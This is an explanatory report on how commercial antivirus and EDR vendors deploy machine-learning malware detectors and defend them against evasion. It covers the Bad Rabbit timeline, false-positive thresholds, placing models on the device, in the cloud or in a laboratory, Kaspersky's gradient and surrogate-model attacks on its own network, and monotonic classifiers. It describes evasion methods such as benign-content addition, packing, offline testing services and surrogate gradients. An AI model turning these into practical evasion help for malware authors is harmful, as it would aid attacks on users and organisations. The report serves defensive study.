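# How commercial antivirus and endpoint detection vendors harden their machine-learning models against evasion

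## How endpoint products use machine learning and how it is evaded

Endpoint security software protects laptops, servers, phones and other networked devices against malicious programs. Antivirus, the older kind, inspects files and tries to block harmful ones, ideally before they run. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) deals with attacks that antivirus fails to block. It records what programs do on a device, alerts security staff to suspicious activity and helps them trace and contain an intrusion. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) makes this distinction for Microsoft's products, with endpoint protection blocking malicious programs and documents and EDR monitoring for signs of a breach after execution. In practice, the two categories overlap considerably. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives covers both under one name in its *Endpoint Prevention and Response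 (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), but it also still tests EDR separately. For its *EDR Detection ManageEngine 2026* (2026), testers set the product to detect without blocking and checked how much of a 14-stage attack it made visible.

Antivirus began with signatures, which are stored patterns or fingerprints that identify known malware or malware families. Signatures raise few false alarms. But *FDM* (2026), a framework for choosing malware-detection methods, explains that an attacker can replace or reorder a program's instructions to make a variant that does the same work but has a different fingerprint. There is also too much new malware for people to write rules for. In 2025, Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor, reported more than 467,000 new threats a day. So vendors train machine-learning models on millions of files labelled malicious or harmless, and the models learn which properties separate the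 two. Attackers evade these models as well as signatures. Evasion means changing a malicious program so that a detector misses it but the program still does its work.

### From file to score

Endpoint products' machine-learning models, and the attacks that evade them, usually deal with portable executable (PE) files, the format of Windows programs and shared libraries. A PE file starts with headers that tell Windows how to load it, followed by sections that hold code and data. It also lists the operating-system functions that the program imports. Many PE files carry a digital signature naming the publisher.

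Static analysis examines such a file without running it. A static model takes as input a list of features, which are measurable properties of the file. EMBER is a public collection of such features that researchers use to train malware models. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) lists the contents of its 2018 edition: header fields, imported and exported functions, section information, readable strings, counts of each byte value, and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look (compressed or encrypted data scores high). The successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), covers 3.2 million files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that its added features include properties of the digital signature, errors that occur when software parses the file, and 76 string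 patterns. Some models, such as MalConv, a neural network that Nguyen and colleagues adapted, work on the raw bytes instead of a hand-made list of features.

Behavioural detection classifies a program by what it does when run, whether on the device, in an emulator or in a sandbox. The features are events such as a changed registry entry, a deleted file, a network connection or code injected into another process.

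Either way, the model turns the features into a score, and the product acts if the score exceeds a threshold the vendor picks. Kaspersky uses ensembles of decision trees for much of its static analysis. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on features, and the ensemble combines the results of many trees.

Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes a scan in two stages, because computing every feature for every file would slow the device down. The product first computes a few features that are quick to extract and condenses them into a similarity hash, a fingerprint that tends to be the same for similar files. Files with the same hash form a bucket. If a bucket held only malware in training, the product flags the file, and if it held only harmless files, the scan ends. For a mixed bucket, the product extracts the slower features and applies a classifier trained only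 for that bucket. Kaspersky does not use this model for buckets that contain too many popular harmless programs, and leaves those files to other technologies.

### One program's path through a product

Endpoint products check an unknown program with the methods that need the least computation first. A reputation lookup compares the file, and often its source, with what the vendor already knows from other machines. Kaspersky's reputation system repeats its analysis later if it has too little information to decide. A signature check looks for known patterns. A truly new program usually passes both checks because nobody has a record of it yet, so the machine-learning models have to classify it.

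Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) gives the times and scores for one such program. At 11:17 on the morning of October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update but was Bad Rabbit, a new ransomware program (malware that encrypts files and demands payment). Defender's local scan flagged the file as suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service, where models using a description of the file also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The service had the device lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network classified the full file as malware with a probability of 81.6%. Microsoft's default threshold for blocking was 90%, so the ransomware ran. Microsoft's online documentation for Defender Antivirus still included these stages of analysis in 2025.

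Meanwhile the service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Microsoft calls this detonation. A second neural network combined the recorded behaviour with the static features and scored the file at 90.7%, just above the blocking threshold. Nine customers had already run the file by the time a tenth downloaded it at 11:31 and Defender blocked it. From then on, Defender could block the file everywhere by its hash, and Microsoft later released a more specific detection for the malware family.

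The model had, in a sense, already classified the file correctly, and Microsoft points out that a customer with a more aggressive setting could have blocked it at the 81.6% score. By Microsoft's account, a 14-minute delay is also not typical. It reports that in an Emotet campaign that began one night in February 2018, Defender protected the first target and the thousand or more that followed within half an hour.

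A sandbox run takes minutes, so products also include an emulator, which imitates a computer inside the scanner and briefly runs the program there. Kaspersky classes data from emulation as "pre-execution" because the program has not yet run on the user's own system, but the method is behavioural in the sense defined above.

If the program does run, the endpoint product monitors its behaviour. This is difficult because harmless software does many of the same things as malware. Microsoft gives the example of creating a service for persistence, which keeps a program running after a restart. A rule against this would also catch many legitimate installers. Defender therefore sends the suspicious behaviour, along with a tree showing which process started which, to models in the cloud that classify the whole pattern.

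Human analysts mostly step in after the automated systems have acted. Microsoft's *Behavior monitoring combined with machine learning spoils a massive Dofoil coin mining* (2018) describes a campaign to install cryptocurrency miners. The models blocked it first, under automatic labels such as Fuery and Cloxer, and an anomaly alert followed within minutes. A response team then identified the malware families and renamed the detections. Analysts do more in EDR, where many alerts are meant for a person to investigate. Microsoft's documentation advises people who test Defender to insist on a round without analysts, so that they measure the engines alone.

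### False positives and the threshold

Why would a vendor let a file run that its own model rates 81.6% likely to be malware? The answer is the number of harmless files in the world. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that a detector flags at a given threshold. Suppose a product scans 100 million harmless files across all its customers at a rate of 1 in 100,000:

100,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000 false alarms.

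Each of those may be a payroll program that stops working, or a driver that Windows needs to start. Kaspersky argues that even one false positive in a million harmless files can have serious consequences. Nguyen and colleagues put the usual limit for products at 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less, which is the 1 in 100,000 of the example. There is no agreed standard. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found that most research concerned with the problem reached rates between 1% and 0.1%, whereas commercial products had produced fewer than 20 false alarms on more than a million files in a 2016 test by the laboratory AV-TEST. (The details of that test set are not public.)

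The gap between research and product is larger than it looks because malware is rare. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 80 harmless files on a network for each malicious one. At that ratio, 100 million harmless files come with 1.25 million malicious ones. The detection model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. On these files, it would correctly detect about 1.18 million malicious ones and raise a million false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be wrong.

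Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but lets more malware through. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier methods detected 69% of the malware in a large dataset released by the vendor Sophos, while their best class of model, an ensemble, detected 80%. In the hypothetical traffic above, roughly 250,000 to 390,000 malicious files would get through. These figures show how much malware a single static model misses when its false positive rate must be this low. They are a poor guide to how much malware reaches customers, because these were research models from 2021 and no vendor ships one of them as its whole product.

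Even setting the threshold is hard at these rates. The Sophos test set holds 2.8 million harmless files, so 1 in 100,000 is about 28 files. In EMBER's 2018 test set, it is one file. A handful of odd programs can move the threshold a long way. Nguyen and colleagues also found that earlier studies had chosen the threshold on the same files they used to report results, which requires knowledge that a vendor does not have on the day of release. This practice could make estimates of the detection rate wrong by 35% or more in relative terms. The correct procedure is to fix the threshold on separate files and then measure the resulting rate.

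### What attackers change and what they know

To get past a model, an attacker only needs the malware to score slightly under the detection threshold, not low enough to be rated harmless.

Attackers can try to evade a model through benign-content addition, which means adding material typical of harmless software to a malicious file to lower its score, while leaving the malicious part unchanged. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that in one common form, criminals impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted code-signing certificates, then sign their malware with them. Researchers showed the same year, against a product from the vendor Cylance, that adding text strings copied from a harmless program can also lower a malicious file's score.

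Attackers can also hide or remove the malicious content. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs, which leaves a static model little to analyze except the signs of packing. Removing telltale features is harder because malware needs some of them to work.

Malware can also evade models that score behaviour. *Evasive Windows Malware* (Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that search a machine for traces of antivirus software and hold back if they find any. Malware that does this in a sandbox leaves the behavioural model no malicious behaviour to score. The paper also evaluated a countermeasure that plants false traces on machines so that the malware holds back there too.

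How well these techniques work depends on what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its design and training data. This is a strong assumption, which NIST studies to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can submit files and see the verdicts but knows little or nothing else. A gray-box attacker falls in between, which for malware detectors usually means knowing the features as well as the verdicts. NIST singles out cybersecurity as a field where knowing the features matters, because a separate step extracts them before the model runs.

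An attacker's level of access to the same product can change. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, notes that someone who has the model on their own machine can study it for as long as they like and may reverse-engineer it, moving from black-box to white-box access. Otherwise, the attacker has to repeatedly make small changes and resubmit, which is laborious, though software can do most of it.

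### Testing offline until nothing fires

Attackers were repeatedly testing malware against antivirus products long before those products used machine learning. Microsoft's 2019 account describes how attackers build a new version of their malware, test it on their own machines against antivirus products, and adjust it until none of them detects it. Only then do they begin the campaign, so the vendor learns of the malware once it is already in use. A model that ships inside the product has the same problem, because attackers can test as many versions against it as they like without the vendor necessarily finding out.

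By 2025, helping malware evade detection had become a trade. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains offering such help that May. One was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the largest services for testing malware against antivirus tools. Other sites in the group sold crypting, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Customers used crypting and testing services together.

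EDR products are harder to get than consumer antivirus because vendors try, not always successfully, to keep criminals from buying them. *Top Tier Target*, a 2025 report by the EDR vendor SentinelOne on attacks against itself, describes a market in bought, rented and stolen access to such products, including offers of "EDR Testing-as-a-Service". A ransomware group called Nitrogen posed as real companies and bought official licences from small resellers. Leaked material on another group, Black Basta, showed that its operators tested against SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks.

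EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that at first went undetected by every antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many vendors' engines at once. The model that catches 94.48% of ordinary malware does substantially worse on these files. It is unknown how many of them went undetected because of deliberate testing by attackers. A full product might also have stopped a program that passed VirusTotal before it finished its work.

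Vendors defend against evasion in five main ways. The first is to keep the model off the customer's device, so that attackers cannot test against it in private. The second is to restrict what the model may learn, so that benign content no longer lowers the score. The third is to include modified and packed malware in the training data. The fourth is to add other models, signatures, emulation and behaviour monitoring. The fifth is to watch for probing and replace the model quickly when someone evades it. Most large products combine several of these defences, and the fact that a file was blocked is not enough to tell which one was responsible. With Bad Rabbit, a sandbox run raised the score enough to block the file. Anyone building or assessing a product has to find out whether its protection usually comes from models that resist manipulation or from the layers around them.

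## Choosing where the model runs: device, cloud or laboratory

A vendor can run a detection model on the customer's device, on its own servers or in its laboratory, and the choice determines how much of the model an attacker can study. A model on the device works without an internet connection, but attackers can extract it and test malware against it in private, as researchers did with Cylance's product in 2019. A cloud model stays on the vendor's servers. The device sends it a file's features and receives a verdict, so the vendor can see an attacker's tests. A laboratory model takes no outside queries. The vendor uses it to produce detection records, which are entries for the product's database of known threats, and ships only those records.

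| Where the model runs | What the customer's machine holds | How an attacker can test malware | Main drawback for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The whole model | Offline, as often as they like | The model has to be small, and attackers can extract it |
| Cloud | Code that extracts features and requests a verdict | By sending queries to the vendor | It needs a connection, and data leaves the device |
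| Laboratory | Detection records | Offline or online, but only against the records | The vendor needs a copy of the malware, or data about it, before it can make a record |

### What vendors keep on the device

Large vendors combine these placements. In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft describes Defender Antivirus as a hybrid. The client, meaning the software on the device, checks a file first and turns to the cloud for threats it cannot identify. Its lightweight models reach a verdict within milliseconds, and some specialise in one type of file, such as Windows programs, PowerShell scripts, Office macros or PDF documents. The client also has the emulator, a memory scanner and a behaviour monitor that uses fixed rules.

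Microsoft runs its larger models, including the kinds that classified Bad Rabbit, in the cloud. For scripts, it pairs a model on the client with one in the cloud.

Kaspersky also reported in 2025 that it uses decision-tree ensembles both in the cloud and on devices, including one called PE Forest that detects tens of thousands of malicious files a day. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, a page on the company's website in August 2026, adds that compact neural networks for behavioural detection run on users' machines.

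The cloud can also help a vendor improve models that run on the device. CrowdStrike (2022) explains that the sensor for its Falcon product, a program on the customer's machine, uploads a list of thousands of numbers describing each file, and that the company stores these lists. Before releasing a new model, CrowdStrike runs it on the stored lists to see which files it would flag, including files the company has never received. It concentrates on files found on many machines, where a false positive would do the most damage. If the new model would wrongly flag one of them, CrowdStrike corrects the error through the cloud's replies to the sensors and adds the file to the next round of training.

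### Laboratory models and detection records

Some models need too much computation for either the device or the cloud. Kaspersky uses neural networks of this kind to process incoming files in its laboratory. They are trained on hundreds of millions of harmless and malicious samples. Kaspersky says one such model detects over 80% of new malicious files. Without a false-positive rate, that figure is hard to compare with detection rates in research papers.

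Kaspersky gets its laboratory's findings onto customers' machines partly through similarity hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one byte of a file changes, so criminals set up servers that hand out a slightly different copy of their malware at each download. A similarity hash, also called a locality-sensitive hash, solves part of this problem because it usually gives nearly identical files the same value.

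Kaspersky improves on this by training the hash function on pairs of files labeled as similar or dissimilar. If X₁ and X₂ are the features of the two files and h is the hash function, training adjusts h so that, for as many pairs as possible, h(X₁) = h(X₂) when the files are similar and h(X₁) ≠ h(X₂) when they are not. Kaspersky trains several such functions because different properties reveal different malware. One function may respond mainly to the structure of a file and another to the text in it.

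A machine-learning system in the laboratory then looks for features that a group of malicious files shares. Kaspersky calculates similarity hashes from those features and publishes them through Kaspersky Security Network, its cloud service. The product on the device calculates the hash of each file it examines and, according to Kaspersky, looks it up in both a local and a cloud database. One record can cover a whole family of malware that constantly changes its form.

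Chistyakov and Andreev argue that this arrangement protects the model completely, because an attacker who reverse-engineers a record learns only how to avoid that record, and the laboratory model generates a new one for the modified malware. The attacker can't reach the model, but the device has to calculate the hashes, so the hash function ships with the product. An attacker can therefore check offline whether a changed file still matches a record in the local database. A file that no longer matches can evade the local database until Kaspersky learns of it and publishes another record.

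Kaspersky has a second way to transfer what its laboratory models have learned to customers' computers, which it calls distillation. It uses a heavy model to label a pool of unknown files, then trains a lightweight model on those labels and ships the lightweight one. The heavy model can use detailed sandbox logs, which would take too long to collect on a customer's computer before a program runs. An attacker can extract the lightweight model from the product, as with any other model on the device. The heavy model may still detect malware that evades the lightweight one, because it has the sandbox logs.

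### The case for the cloud

At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Parikh, Stewart and Treit presented Microsoft's argument for cloud models. They said that models on the client protect disconnected machines but allow "silent adversarial brute force attacks", meaning repeated testing out of the vendor's sight. Cloud models prevent this hidden testing and hardly slow the customer's machine. A year later, Microsoft said that attackers must either give up testing or test against the cloud, where Microsoft can observe them and react before the campaign begins.

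Kaspersky reached the same conclusion in 2019. Chistyakov and Andreev cite its Android product as an example. A program on the phone collects the features of a newly installed app and sends them to a cloud model, which returns a decision immediately. They concede that an attacker could still try brute force against the cloud, but say this would be slow and easy for the vendor to detect.

They also give two reasons less related to testing. A model can produce slightly different results on different processors, so an attacker might craft a file that only some phones misclassify. Someone with full access to a model may also be able to work out what was in its training data.

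*Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), from the independent tester AV-Comparatives, states that keeping parts of the protection in the cloud prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new detection rules.

A cloud model prevents private testing by design, since the attacker has no copy to test against. Whether the vendor will notice the testing depends on its monitoring, and neither company gives figures for how often it catches anyone. Parikh and colleagues put Defender's traffic at about 2.3 billion queries a day, so an attacker who submitted 1,000 variants in a day would account for one query in 2.3 million. Brute force probably leaves a recognisable pattern, such as a long series of nearly identical files from a few machines, but the vendor has to be looking for it.

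A hybrid product also lets an attacker test variants offline against the client's models and expose to the cloud only those that pass.

In a Kaspersky paper, Chistyakov and Andreev advise against putting models on client products such as phones, and say that Kaspersky itself uses cloud models or laboratory-made records. But they also recommend monotonic models, whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds something, for use on the endpoint. Kaspersky's product descriptions from 2021, 2025 and 2026 nevertheless all include models on the customer's device.

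### What the cloud costs

The most obvious drawback of cloud analysis is delay, since Defender locks a suspicious file while the cloud analyses it, as it did with Bad Rabbit. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* says that administrators can set how long the lock lasts. A cloud verdict takes longer than a local one but arrives much sooner than an update with a new signature. Microsoft says that in many cases block at first sight cuts the response time for new malware from hours to seconds. The client settles most cases by itself, so few files wait.

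Disconnected machines are a bigger problem. For its March 2026 test, AV-Comparatives scanned 10,000 recent malicious files with each product, once with an internet connection and once without. These are some of the results:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
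| Sophos | 85.5% | 96.8% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |

Microsoft's scans missed 1,080 of the 10,000 files offline and 190 online. Bitdefender's result was the same either way, so a product can do well on such a test without relying on the cloud during scans.

The gap does not directly measure what cloud models contribute, because the connection also gives products access to reputation data and cloud signatures. It may also understate the problem for brand-new malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and tested fully updated products in early March, so vendors had about a month to add the files to their local databases.

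When a scan missed a file, the testers ran it, but only online. Total protection then rose to 99.93% for Microsoft and 99.17% for Panda. The test therefore did not measure how much behavioural detection would have caught offline. Working offline can also increase false positives, because the product cannot check a file against the vendor's online list of harmless software.

Some machines never connect to the internet, such as factory control systems that their operators keep isolated. AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) requires a product to stop programs from running after a simulated break-in while fully offline, and still allow a legitimate offline update. Two products met all the requirements.

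Even on an ordinary office network, much of a product's protection can depend on its connection to the cloud. Microsoft turns cloud protection on by default. According to Microsoft, an organisation that turns it off loses several protections, including block at first sight, emergency signature updates and the full effect of some rules against suspicious programs. Microsoft's feature against tampering with security settings also depends on cloud protection. Anyone assessing a product should therefore test it with the settings and connection the customer will use.

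The remaining drawback of uploading files is the risk to privacy. An uploaded file may be a contract, a medical record or a company's unreleased software. By default, Defender sends most samples automatically but asks the user first if a file is likely to contain personal information. Administrators can forbid uploads, but this disables block at first sight. CrowdStrike reports that some customers share files with it and others keep them in-house.

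In a 2021 account of attacks on models like its own, Kaspersky says that cloud detectors typically receive features extracted on the device instead of the file itself, because of strict legal restrictions on sending information from users' machines and limits on traffic. The features take up little space and reveal less about the customer. But the code that extracts them has to be on the device, where an attacker can reverse-engineer it to learn what the cloud model takes as input. Sending features therefore gives the attacker gray-box access, while uploading the whole file would have left them with black-box access.

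### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

Kaspersky's 2021 study, *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, tested how much a model's placement protects it. The researchers built a neural network similar to the one in their product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The network used static features of Windows programs: header fields, the number and size of sections, byte statistics for each section, and the text in the file. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

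They started with white-box access, which an attacker would have after extracting the model from a device. With the whole network available, they could calculate its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature would change the score. An algorithm then repeatedly made whichever feature changes lowered the score most. It could only add sections and text, because removing or changing existing content might break the malware. This report calls this method benign-content addition, and here the gradient guided the choice of additions.

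The attack removed about 89% of the detections. Of 1,000 malicious files, the network would normally detect about 600, but after the attack it would detect only about 66. Adding text alone removed 80%, and changing only the section statistics removed about 73%, so hardening one group of features would not have been enough.

These figures, including the 89%, are for simulated modifications. The algorithm worked on lists of features, with rules to keep the lists consistent with a real file. For simplicity, the researchers did not look for actual text to match every change, although they say that doing so would have made almost no difference. Turning all the modifications into working malware would take extra effort.

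The researchers also looked for a single block of added content that would work on any file. They averaged the sections their algorithm had produced and added the result to other malware, which removed only 17% of detections. Grouping the sections and averaging within each group raised this to between 25% and 30%. The successful modifications were mostly tailored to individual files, and tailoring them required the gradient. This favours hiding the model, as long as the attacker has no other way to get a useful gradient.

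### The defences Kaspersky tried

Where a neural network runs would matter much less if it could withstand an attacker who had a copy of it. Kaspersky tried three ways to make a network this robust without changing its basic design.

One defence Kaspersky tested was distillation, which here means training a second network on the scores of the first, in the hope that the second network's gradient will be less useful to an attacker. This is different from the distillation used to pack laboratory models for customers. Other researchers had reported success with this defence on some tasks, but in Kaspersky's test the attack still fooled the new network easily.

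The researchers also added noise to the training data by giving each file a random number of extra sections with statistically typical properties and switching on each element of the text features with a probability of 5%. This was meant to make the network less sensitive to irrelevant additions, but it did not work either. One likely reason is that random additions seldom resemble the ones an attacker would choose. Adversarial data augmentation is meant to address this by training the model on deliberately modified malware.

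The most promising of the three attempts tried to detect that a file had been tampered with, rather than change the verdict. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly sets some of the values inside the network to zero. Vendors normally turn dropout off when the model is in use, but Kaspersky left it on and scored each file several times, so the score varied a little from one run to the next. The scores of modified malware varied considerably more than those of the original malware. With a suitable cut-off, the check caught 50% of the modified samples while wrongly flagging around 10% of the unmodified ones.

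This result is difficult to apply to a product. The unmodified samples in the comparison were also malware, so flagging them does no harm. A vendor needs to know how many harmless files the check would flag, and Kaspersky doesn't give that number. If the check also flagged 10% of harmless files, its false-positive rate would be 10,000 times the rate the researchers had set for the network. The check would still miss half of the modified malware, and an attacker who knew about it could try to keep the variation low.

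Kaspersky also considered monotonic networks, which would make this attack unworkable because added content can never lower the score. But it concluded that no machine-learning method protects against every kind of adversarial attack.

### Surrogate models

Kaspersky also tested whether keeping the model in the cloud helps. In the gray-box version of the attack, the attacker has no access to the model itself, so they train a surrogate model to imitate the hidden detector and calculate the gradient from that.

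The researchers collected a large set of harmless and malicious files that the original network had not been trained on. They labelled the files in two ways, with the full product's verdicts or with the network's alone. They trained several surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, ran the attack on each, and tested the results on the original network.

The attack worked about as well with the surrogate as with full access to the original network. It needed more steps but in some cases gave better results. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the experiment as showing that knowing the features is enough for such an attack.

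This weakens the argument that cloud testing is visible to the vendor. A vendor might recognise brute force by its pattern, but an attacker training a surrogate only has to scan many ordinary files, most of which the vendor may already know. That could look like a customer scanning a large disk. The attacker does the suspicious part, repeatedly modifying the malware, on their own machine, as they did when models shipped with the product. They return to the cloud only to check the finished file, or skip the check and begin the campaign.

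Kaspersky's researchers had some advantages over a real attacker. They already knew how the features worked, which an outsider would have to reconstruct from the product's code, and they had access to a security company's file collection. Their surrogates were also neural networks, like the target, so the experiment does not show how well a surrogate would imitate a cloud service that combines many different kinds of models. Kaspersky presumes that other vendors' detectors are vulnerable too, and cites successful attacks on decision-tree models, but it could not test this because it had no access to those vendors' models.

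A vendor can make its model harder to imitate by uploading the whole file and extracting the features on its own servers. Kaspersky considers this black-box arrangement the most difficult to attack, and left it out of the experiment. The legal and traffic limits usually prevent a vendor from uploading every file, but it can upload the suspicious ones, as Microsoft does when its cloud models cannot reach a verdict from a file's description. An attacker with a good surrogate of the description-based models would still have to evade a neural network whose inputs they cannot learn from the client.

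Moving a model off the device therefore makes evasion more work without making the model more robust. The attacker has to reverse-engineer the feature extraction, collect and label a large set of files, and train a surrogate model. Some of that work produces queries the vendor can log. The surrogate also becomes less accurate when the vendor changes the hidden model, which it can do on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. A criminal group whose income depends on a single malware family may find this worth the effort, while many others will look for an easier target.

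Kaspersky does not claim that its cloud models are immune. Its *Artificial intelligence*, which quotes lead data scientist Alexey Antonov on the same line of research, says there is no universal protection against such attacks yet. In the 2021 study, Kaspersky relies instead on the rest of the product: other models, detection rules, behavioural data and human analysts. According to Kaspersky, confusing one model is not enough to make its products misclassify malware. That is plausible, but the experiment measured evasion only against the network itself, so it does not show how many of the modified samples the other layers would have stopped.

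## Limiting the model to evidence of malice: monotonic constraints

Adding benign content to a malicious file works because ordinary models learn to raise a file's score for some features and lower it for others. An attacker who can't remove the features that raise the score can add ones that lower it, even when the model is hidden in the cloud. A monotonic classifier prevents this because no added feature can lower its score. Researchers at Kaspersky published a design for such models in 2018, and Microsoft deployed its first ones late that year.

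### The definition

Describe a file by a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each feature. Write x ≤ x′ if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i. A model f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) turned this definition into a defence in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. If the model already scores a piece of malware above the threshold, and the attacker can only increase the malware's features, then every variant the attacker can make also scores above the threshold. This guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker adds or how well they know the model, so it covers white-box attacks.

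Monotonic constraints give a stronger guarantee than most provable defences. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the usual guarantees cover only small changes to the input. This suits images, where a person would notice a large change. But people don't normally look at a program's bytes, so a malware author can add as many as they like provided the program still runs.

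A vendor can also constrain some features and leave the rest free. The guarantee then covers only attacks that leave the free features alone.

The vendor also has to decide which direction counts as an increase for each feature. An attacker can easily make a program import extra functions but can't easily drop the ones it uses, so "imports this function" can be used unchanged. Incer and colleagues judged that anyone can strip a digital signature but few malware authors can obtain one from a trusted company, so they set that feature to 1 when the trusted signature is missing.

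### Building the constraint into a model

Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a starting value b, called the bias, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Since σ always rises with z, the model is monotonic as long as no weight is negative. If a feature points towards harmlessness, training under this constraint typically pushes its weight to zero, so the model ignores that feature.

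Boosted trees need a constraint on each split. If a split tests whether a program wrote at least 32 files, for example, the prediction on the "yes" branch must be at least as high as on the "no" branch. Splits further down the tree could reverse this order, so XGBoost, the tree-boosting software that Incer and colleagues used, sets upper and lower bounds on the predictions and passes them down to every subtree. This makes each tree monotonic, so the final score, which is the sum of the trees' predictions, is monotonic too.

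In a neural network, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through an activation function. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease as their input increases, every layer is monotonic and so is the whole network. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) started with a network of this kind that took yes-or-no features as input, then relaxed the constraint in several ways to try to recover the lost accuracy.

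Constraining only part of a neural network can reduce detection without preventing evasion. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this on DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Requiring non-negative weights in the output layer alone lowered F1 from 37.5% to 17.5%, and a white-box attack still evaded the network every time because added features could lower the values that reached the output layer. When every layer had non-negative weights, no attack succeeded, but F1 fell further, to 13.1%.

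For networks that read raw bytes, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported that non-negative weights significantly increased robustness with little loss of accuracy. But *Mal2GCN* (2021) notes that other studies later evaded the constrained version of MalConv, one such network, by appending content to files. It attributes the failure to MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte value into a list of learned numbers. Even with non-negative numbers in that layer, the network isn't monotonic, probably because byte values are labels, and swapping one for another is neither an increase nor a decrease. So a vendor's statement that its network has non-negative weights doesn't establish the guarantee, which requires the whole path from file to score to be monotonic.

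### A worked example

Take an invented logistic regression model with a bias of −3. It has learned three malicious features: installing a service that survives a restart (weight 2.0), writing into another program's memory (1.8) and packing (1.2). A file with all three scores

σ(−3 + 2.0 + 1.8 + 1.2) = σ(2) = 0.88.

The model has also learned three benign features, each with a weight of −1: a valid signature, complete version information and text typical of office software. If the attacker adds all three, the score falls to

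σ(2 − 3) = σ(−1) = 0.27.

In a constrained model those three weights can't be negative. If they are zero and the others are unchanged, the score stays at 0.88.

A legitimate remote-administration tool also installs a service, writes into other programs' memory and is packed. It has the three benign features because it really is a signed office product.

| File | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
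|---|---|---|
| Malware with the three malicious features | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same malware with the three benign features added | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| The legitimate tool | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The disguised malware and the tool have identical features, so neither model can tell them apart. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the ordinary model passes both and the constrained model flags both. To stop blocking the tool, the vendor has to raise the threshold above 0.88, which lets the malware through even without a disguise. The constrained model can then detect only malware with additional malicious features. One more feature with a weight of 1.0, for instance, would raise the score to σ(3) = 0.95.

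In practice, a vendor would retrain the model under the constraint instead of deleting the negative weights. Training would then also reduce the weights of malicious features that many harmless programs share. This would keep some harmless files from being flagged, but malware that relies on those features would score lower too.

### How much detection it costs

Incer and colleagues measured how much monotonic constraints worsen detection, using 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, which was true of 78% of the collection. An earlier project had extracted about 200,000 yes-or-no features from these programs, some static and some from sandbox runs.

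The researchers spent most of their effort deciding which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They had to remove features that an attacker could easily both increase and decrease. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories, one of them only in part, and reworked several of the eight to fit the constraint.

| Feature | Treatment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Kept, with static and run-time imports merged | Easy to add, hard to remove, but easy to swap one kind for the other |
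| Number of file operations | Split into steps such as "at least 32 files opened" | An attacker can add operations but can't easily drop necessary ones |
| Packer | Reduced to "any packer found" | Switching packers is easy, but giving up packing exposes the code |
| Signature | Kept for trusted signers only, as "missing" | Anyone can create their own signature |
| Entropy and section hashes | Dropped | Easy to change |
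| Contacted network addresses | Dropped | Easy to change |

About 100,000 features remained. To imitate a vendor that has only past files to learn from, the researchers picked five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date and tested on the next 40,000. On average, an ordinary XGBoost model with all the features detected 74.6% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotonic model with the reduced features detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for the July 2013 date to about 20 for June 2014.

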